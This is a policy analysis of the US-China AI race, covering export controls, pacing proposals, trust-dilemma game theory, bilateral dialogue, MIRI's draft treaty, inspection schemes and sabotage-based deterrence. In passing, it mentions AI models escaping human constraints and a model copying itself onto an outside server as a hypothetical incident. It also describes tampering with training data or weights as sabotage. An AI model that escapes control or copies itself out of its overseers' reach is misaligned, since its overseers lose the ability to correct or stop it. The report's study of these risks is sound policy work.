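Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of using a lead to gain time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study misbehaviour that earlier models were too weak to show.

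Amodei wants to keep export controls throughout. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He told ChinaTalk that people are "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone. On this view, the controls let America be cautious without China overtaking it. Anthropic credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power.

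This strategy is coherent, and the two-state game supports it if the lead is large. But a leader can't delay its work by more than its lead without being overtaken, and Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, that lead would run out after 14 months. By then the Americans would have delayed their work by seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models, but the rest of the delay would have to come from a bigger lead or an agreement.

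Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. This interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason not to let the leading companies decide how fast everyone may go.

### How controls could make a rival hurry

Critics see a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a critic who faults Amodei for ignoring this problem and emphasising hostility towards China over cooperation. A Chinese official can't easily tell whether the United States wants its lead to make AI safer or to dominate China. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

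In the two-state game, fear of this kind makes second place worth less. If China valued second place at 20 instead of 40, its gain from rushing against a careful, distant leader would rise from about 3 to about 5. Controls could therefore make the leader more careful while making the laggard more reckless. The net effect on safety would depend on how likely the laggard was to win anyway.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes an American strategy of combining controls with a buildup of computing power at home, and expects China to turn to self-reliance and secrecy, among other responses. China wouldn't need as many chips as the United States. It could put enough of them in one place for a single developer to keep up, and hide them in an industrial area that already uses a lot of electricity. CSIS warns that American officials might not learn of a major advance until one or two years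 after it happened.

If controls lead to that secrecy, they make mutual restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals slow down together because each can see what the other is doing. A state that suspects a hidden project must consider that its rival may already be ahead.

Taiwan adds a more immediate danger, because both countries want chips from its factories and China claims the island. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. It is unclear how much chip controls add to that risk, since the dispute over Taiwan is far older than the controls. They could weaken China's interest in keeping Taiwan's factories undamaged by reducing what China can buy from them.

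### Using controls as a bargaining chip

A government that thinks controls are harmful could still use them as a bargaining tool. The United States might offer China more chips if China limited its most dangerous AI projects and let inspectors verify the limits. China would then have a reason to agree, and a reason to comply if the United States threatened to withdraw the offer. This could work only if China wants the chips and both sides believe that American policy will last.

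Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on both conditions. It argues that better algorithms and smuggling keep reducing the value of chip limits, and it calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". If the value of the controls is falling, the United States should trade them soon or not at all. A Chinese negotiator also has little reason to make lasting concessions for a licence that the same administration or the next one might cancel.

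An offer to sell chips can be a weak concession, since Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. China might value other concessions more, such as access to EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory. But those would also do the most to end its dependence, so the United States would find them hard to reverse.

Washington has already traded some controls for minerals, though not for AI safety. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to export more rare earths. This shows that controls can have bargaining value, but it also gives allies a reason to hesitate. The Dutch government, for example, will be less willing to give up ASML's sales for security if Washington might exchange its own restrictions for a trade deal.

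### Whether the states have to race at all

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI that could defeat a great power could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow that state's government.

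If the dangers are that great, Katzke and Futerman conclude, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. It would build it only if it expected the other to do so, which makes the race a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

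10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

that is, when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That reassuring figure depends on the payoffs. The earlier two-state game also becomes a trust dilemma if second place is worth 60 instead of 40. Being careful then gives a state 76 if its rival is careful and 50 if its rival rushes, while rushing gives it 73.2 and 60 respectively. The state should be careful only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will be too. Making second place more bearable can therefore turn an unavoidable race into an avoidable one, but each state may still need a lot of evidence that the other will be careful.

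*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can keep both sides racing however large the shared disaster would be. A state that is sure its rival will go ahead faces most of the danger anyway, so the size of the danger gives it little reason to stop. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state may rationally build superintelligence in these circumstances. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own project and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. That government goes ahead, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent.

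*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. These arguments are strongest for a sudden leap to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that if AI improves gradually, other states could keep up, and that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Chip controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese banks and hospitals as well as to any secret superintelligence project, which makes it harder for Washington to persuade Beijing that it is worried only about such a project.

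### What the United States has done with its lead

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a useful test of whether a state is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. A racing state has two priorities: to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Export controls serve the second priority, but a state that limits a rival's chips in order to develop its own AI more carefully would not have the first.

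By that test, the federal government has mostly been racing. It shortened its planned review of new models because it feared losing the American lead, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would require it to write a strategy for winning the race. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

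When Trump announced the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The government held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for a few days or weeks because it feared cyberattacks, but it did not ask either company to develop its next model more slowly.

American companies have not slowed down much either. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, as models increasingly helped build their successors. Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Most of these early steps towards slower development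 are still requests or promises.

Amodei's best defence is that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, so the lead may only now be worth using for one. That is reasonable about the past, but a lead only gives a government room to be cautious, and the United States has shown little interest in using its control of the chips to slow down. Amodei's case for export controls as a safety measure therefore depends on a policy that the United States hasn't adopted.

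### How China has answered

China has retaliated most clearly by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its limits on chipmaking machines, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers use. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals essential for powerful magnets, but this was mainly a response to American tariffs.

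China took its largest step on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It promised case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. China modelled the rule's reach on American export law, which also covers goods made abroad. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each government suspended its new rule for a year.

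The timing leaves little doubt that controls provoked some of this retaliation. The retaliation also worked, since Washington gave up or delayed restrictions to keep the minerals coming. But a mineral embargo doesn't make Chinese developers build AI faster or less carefully. The retaliation is evidence that the controls worsened a trade conflict, which is bad for trust, but not that they sped up the AI race.

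Budgets are better evidence on that point. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round followed American restrictions on Huawei, and the third, about as large as the first two together, followed the AI chip controls. Spending was rising anyway, so the controls can't explain all of the increase, but it is what one would expect if they made self-reliance more urgent.

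The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Huawei withholds figures that outsiders need to assess its largest systems, and a secret state project would not appear in public records. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreign researchers can test them within days. The Chinese government is reportedly considering limits on such releases. If it adopts them, American officials will know less about how close China is, which makes restraint harder to sustain in the 2026 models of the race.

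In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

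Publishing an essay is easier than slowing down, and Beijing can talk about shared dangers while it builds as fast as its chips allow. China also gains if such talk persuades others to relax their controls. Still, a trust dilemma exists only if both sides regard disaster as a shared loss, and the essay suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese leadership do. If Chinese officials cared only about winning, they would have little reason to let the party's main journal publish a warning that winning the race might kill party members.

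### Companies that slow down together

Companies face the same problem as states, but an agreement between them may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a promise to release weaker models could count. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The law allows a company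 to slow down on its own, and a rival to notice and do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models restrain each other in this way. Common safety tests are also easier to defend in court than a common speed limit, because customers benefit from safer products but lose if every company holds back its best model. If Congress set the speed limit, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement.

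## Agreements between states to limit AI development

No agreement between states limits how much compute a developer may use or what it may build. The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI and have promised to warn each other of serious incidents. Researchers have designed much stricter arrangements, including one that would ban large training runs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

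During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement still uses the term "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

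Neither the US nor China has said what counts as an incident. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither side was obliged to use the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow either, but both could recognise a nuclear crisis. A model that copies itself onto an outside server might look like an emergency to one government and a software fault to the other.

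Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether one counts discussions held during trade talks or at a technical level. China's commerce ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before the state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They then promised another round by November. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Two weeks later, an opinion article in Caixin on what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it took place.

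Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the understanding in a television interview and didn't define "major". Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer weighs a machine's advice or always approves it.

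None of these commitments restricts AI development. They are also not legally binding, so either president could drop them. Their value is political, because other governments would be less likely to believe a government's later promises if it hid an incident it had promised to report.

The United States and China also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, suggests a more practical agenda in *中美11月人工智能対話谈什么*, in which the two governments define a "major risk", list the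 incidents they must report, set a deadline for reporting them and decide what happens if one side fails to report.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

The most detailed proposal for a binding limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members would stop exporting AI chips to states that stayed out.

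The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers could do training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for the main training of V3 in 2024, and one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. People could keep using existing models, so the treaty would hold AI at roughly its current level.

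To enforce the caps, the coalition would register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about half a million dollars in 2025. Owners would have to move these chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were running. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were registered immediately. By comparison, the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies allows nearly fifty times as much computing power without a licence.

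The 16-chip limit follows from the cap. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year, so somebody with an unregistered group would need five years to reach 10²⁴. They could pass 10²², the level at which a run needs monitoring, in under three weeks. The treaty could therefore keep small groups away from banned runs for years but would have to trust them to declare the smaller ones.

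The draft also restricts research, which no existing law on frontier AI does. Member states would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify, such as developing more efficient training algorithms or ways to train across computers in different locations. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers. The research ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since an algorithm can be short enough to write on a whiteboard. American courts might also strike down the ban if Mark and Scher are right that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms.

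A member that suspected cheating could demand an inspection of an undeclared site. Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy the facilities of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed the agreement. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that progress in AI could make it less so.

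The chips already smuggled into China would make its first declaration under a treaty hard to verify. Inspectors would normally compare a state's declaration with suppliers' sales records, but Nvidia's records list many of the smuggled chips as being in Malaysia or Singapore. If China declared 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, nobody outside the country could tell whether it had another 300,000. The longer smuggling continues before a treaty, the less reliable the first count will be.

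### How soon better algorithms would defeat the cap

A cap limits what developers can build only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the cap stops protecting against that ability after

t = ln(C / 10²⁴) / ln(r)

years, where *C* is the compute the ability takes today. The table gives the result for a model on Grok 4's scale and for a hypothetical one twenty times larger.

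| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | Ability that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 23 years |
| 2-fold | 9 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 4 years |

If progress is threefold a year, as is usually assumed, the cap would be worth having but would not last long enough to rely on. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. If the restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would last almost three times as long.

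Nobody knows whether these limits would hold back research on better algorithms. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so the register would slow them somewhat even without a ban. But Amodei says models increasingly help to build their successors, and the draft agreement lets people keep using the models they have. A state could run thousands of copies of a model on registered chips to develop better algorithms without training anything, and inspectors who checked only for training would miss it.

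The coalition could also lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in just over three weeks, so the coalition would have to register much smaller groups of chips. Eventually it would have to inspect university departments and perhaps the owners of gaming computers. Such a treaty can give safety researchers years to work, but its inspections would become more intrusive the longer it lasted.

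### An inspection agency, a chip bargain and an allied project

Other proposed agreements would let frontier development continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines several of them, with access to chips as the main reward for taking part.

His International AI Agency borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. States would regulate their own developers, for instance by requiring notice and a risk assessment before a large training run. The agency would check that each state was regulating properly, at first by reviewing its rules and later by auditing data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help members share the benefits of the technology. It could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, so states wouldn't have to create it all at once.

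Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to pass inspection, because only those the agency had certified could import advanced chips. It copies the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Each chip would have its own identity number, and inspectors would check random samples against a register. Features on the chip itself could come later.

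This would give the suppliers a lot of influence over a country such as Malaysia, which wants data centres but can't make the chips for them. They would have less influence over China, whose own chip industry is small by Nvidia's standards but growing, and almost none over the United States, which has the most advanced developers, because nobody could credibly cut it off. The original NPT had a similar imbalance. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, which they have not achieved. China, one of the five, denounced the treaty as discriminatory and didn't join until 1992. It would be very unlikely to accept the role of a customer state in an AI version.

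Belfield's last proposal is a joint project between the United States, its allies and their companies, which would eventually carry out all frontier training at a few highly secure sites. With fewer sites, there would be less to steal, and companies inside the alliance would no longer race each other. He expected the cost of training to push governments and companies together, but Amazon and others have so far paid for training themselves. He leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase. If Chinese officials saw the United States gather its best researchers and chips into one guarded project, they would have good reason to start their own, years before anyone offered them an agreement.

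| Proposal | Who must join | What inspectors count | How they would notice cheating | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China, then others | Training operations, groups of more than 16 H100s, restricted research | Chip register, inspections, interviews, intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| International AI Agency | States with frontier developers | Whether each state enforces its own rules | Reports on chip use, data-centre audits | Loss of certification |
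| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-supplying states and their customers | Individual advanced chips | Register checked by random audits | No more imported chips |
| Allied project | The United States, its allies and their companies | Frontier training outside the shared sites | National rules and data-centre reports | No large concentrations of chips for the offender |

All of these need someone to look for what states haven't declared. Aarne and Petrie, who proposed the flexible guarantee processor, expect national intelligence agencies to do much of this and pass what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. The body would keep a register of chips, chip factories and data centres. It could post one inspector from each bloc at every factory that makes the security hardware, and distribute finished devices at random so that nobody could arrange to buy a batch they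 had tampered with.

### Chips and enriched uranium

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is strongest at the start of the supply chain. Making either enriched uranium or advanced chips takes rare equipment and a large plant, so a few suppliers can control who gets them. Chip production is the more concentrated of the two. Belfield notes that each kind of dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

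Chips also become obsolete quickly. Uranium enriched in the 1960s would still work in a bomb, but a data centre full of A100 chips from 2020 is already poorly suited to training a frontier model. A state that loses its supply of new chips therefore falls further behind every year.

Uranium controls are a poor model for inspecting AI chips. Civilian reactors mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell one from the other. No measurement of a chip shows whether it will train a medical model or a dangerous one. Physics also limits how little uranium a bomb can contain, whereas better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. The IAEA takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the quantity from which a state might make a bomb. Theft is also harder to contain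 with AI, because a thief can make unlimited copies of a stolen model but not of a stolen bomb.

Perhaps the biggest difference is how quickly a state could break out of an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for one weapon, so that others had time to react. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it expelled the inspectors and used all of them at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4's total, in

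5 × 10²⁶ / (2 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. The United States could do it in a day or so. In reality the chips are of different kinds in different places, and a developer would need months of experiments first. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take China nearly five months even on this generous assumption. But the warning time is short because both countries would keep enormous numbers of chips for ordinary business, and an agreement would have to lengthen it by locking the chips' functions or restricting the links between them.

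Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, which the government ran away from the declared sites they regularly visited. The IAEA later gained wider access in states that agreed to it. When it finds a violation, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI agency caught either country cheating, no higher authority could punish that country, so the realistic penalty would be that the other one resumed training.

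### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. If one state looked close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them, or that it would lose control of the AI and everyone would die. They would therefore sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think states are already in it.

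The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's projects, then covertly spoil a training run, perhaps by having an insider tamper with the data or the weights. It might then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with cyber weapons, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack need not kill many people.

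Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because everybody can see a missile launch but a state might not know that its rival was close to superintelligence until too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are easy to spy on and that a project of this size would leave plenty of traces. That is probably true today, since no developer claims it can keep out the most capable states. But developers are trying to improve their security to prevent theft of their weights, and each improvement also makes it harder for rivals to see what they are doing. MAIM works best if everyone's security stays bad, but that would also leave the most dangerous models easy to steal.

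The risk that sabotage will escalate is harder to answer. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Indiana would be an attack on the United States, whatever message Beijing sent with it, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that sabotage can start small and deniable, but small sabotage may not be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A developer can restore a spoiled training run from a saved copy, so an attacker who wanted to stop a well-funded project would have to keep escalating.

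States would also have to decide what would trigger an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's treaty, argues that states would need clear red lines, drawn well before superintelligence, because the last steps might happen very fast. Hendrycks and Khoja propose watching for AI research that runs without people and builds on its own results, and point out that deterrence has often worked without precise lines. But AI research is being automated gradually. If models do half of a company's research this year and three-quarters next year, a rival state has no obvious point at which to act, and if it misjudges the threat, it could start a war in response to an ordinary product launch.

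Little evidence so far suggests that fear of sabotage restrains anyone. American companies have sped up in 2026, and neither government is publicly known to have attacked the other's training runs. Supporters of the theory can say that superintelligence hasn't been close enough. They may be right, but that would mean the theory can't be tested until the stakes are highest.

Like MAIM, MIRI's treaty resorts to sabotage if everything else fails. But it adds an agreed definition of the offence and inspectors who can show that it hasn't happened, both of which critics say MAIM lacks. Even people who think deterrence is the only realistic restraint therefore have a reason to want parts of the treaty, such as a register of large clusters or notice of large training runs.

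### What might persuade either side to sign

The United States would lose more than China from an equal cap on training runs, because the cap would stop American companies from using their much larger stock of compute to build better models than Chinese developers can. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

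Xi's proposals for cooperation don't show that China would sign an agreement soon, because he risks little by proposing cooperation that Trump will refuse. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators saw American interest in AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race. A government that believes it is catching up has less reason to accept a freeze, particularly one that leaves the other side with most of the chips.

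A frightening accident could change both governments' minds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so the crisis gave urgency to an idea that diplomats had already worked out. This history is the best argument for drafting AI treaties before states are willing to sign them. An AI accident might do less to bring about an agreement than the missile crisis did if the two sides disagreed about its cause, so a working channel for discussing incidents would matter a great deal.

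American politics would be an obstacle even with a willing president. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. China would find it easier to trust an agreement that each side could check continuously and leave without having lost much, which favours small steps over one sweeping deal.

The two countries could start by telling each other about very large training runs before they begin. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of ballistic missile launches, without limiting how many missiles either could test. Each side would get practice in checking the other's declarations about training runs against what its own satellites and spies could see. The governments might start by sharing only the date and a broad size range, to avoid giving a lagging rival useful details.

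Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to address tariffs. A published list of incidents that each side must report, with a deadline, would be a modest request for that meeting. It would be the first AI commitment between the two countries specific enough that either could tell if the other broke it, though it would not slow AI development in either country.
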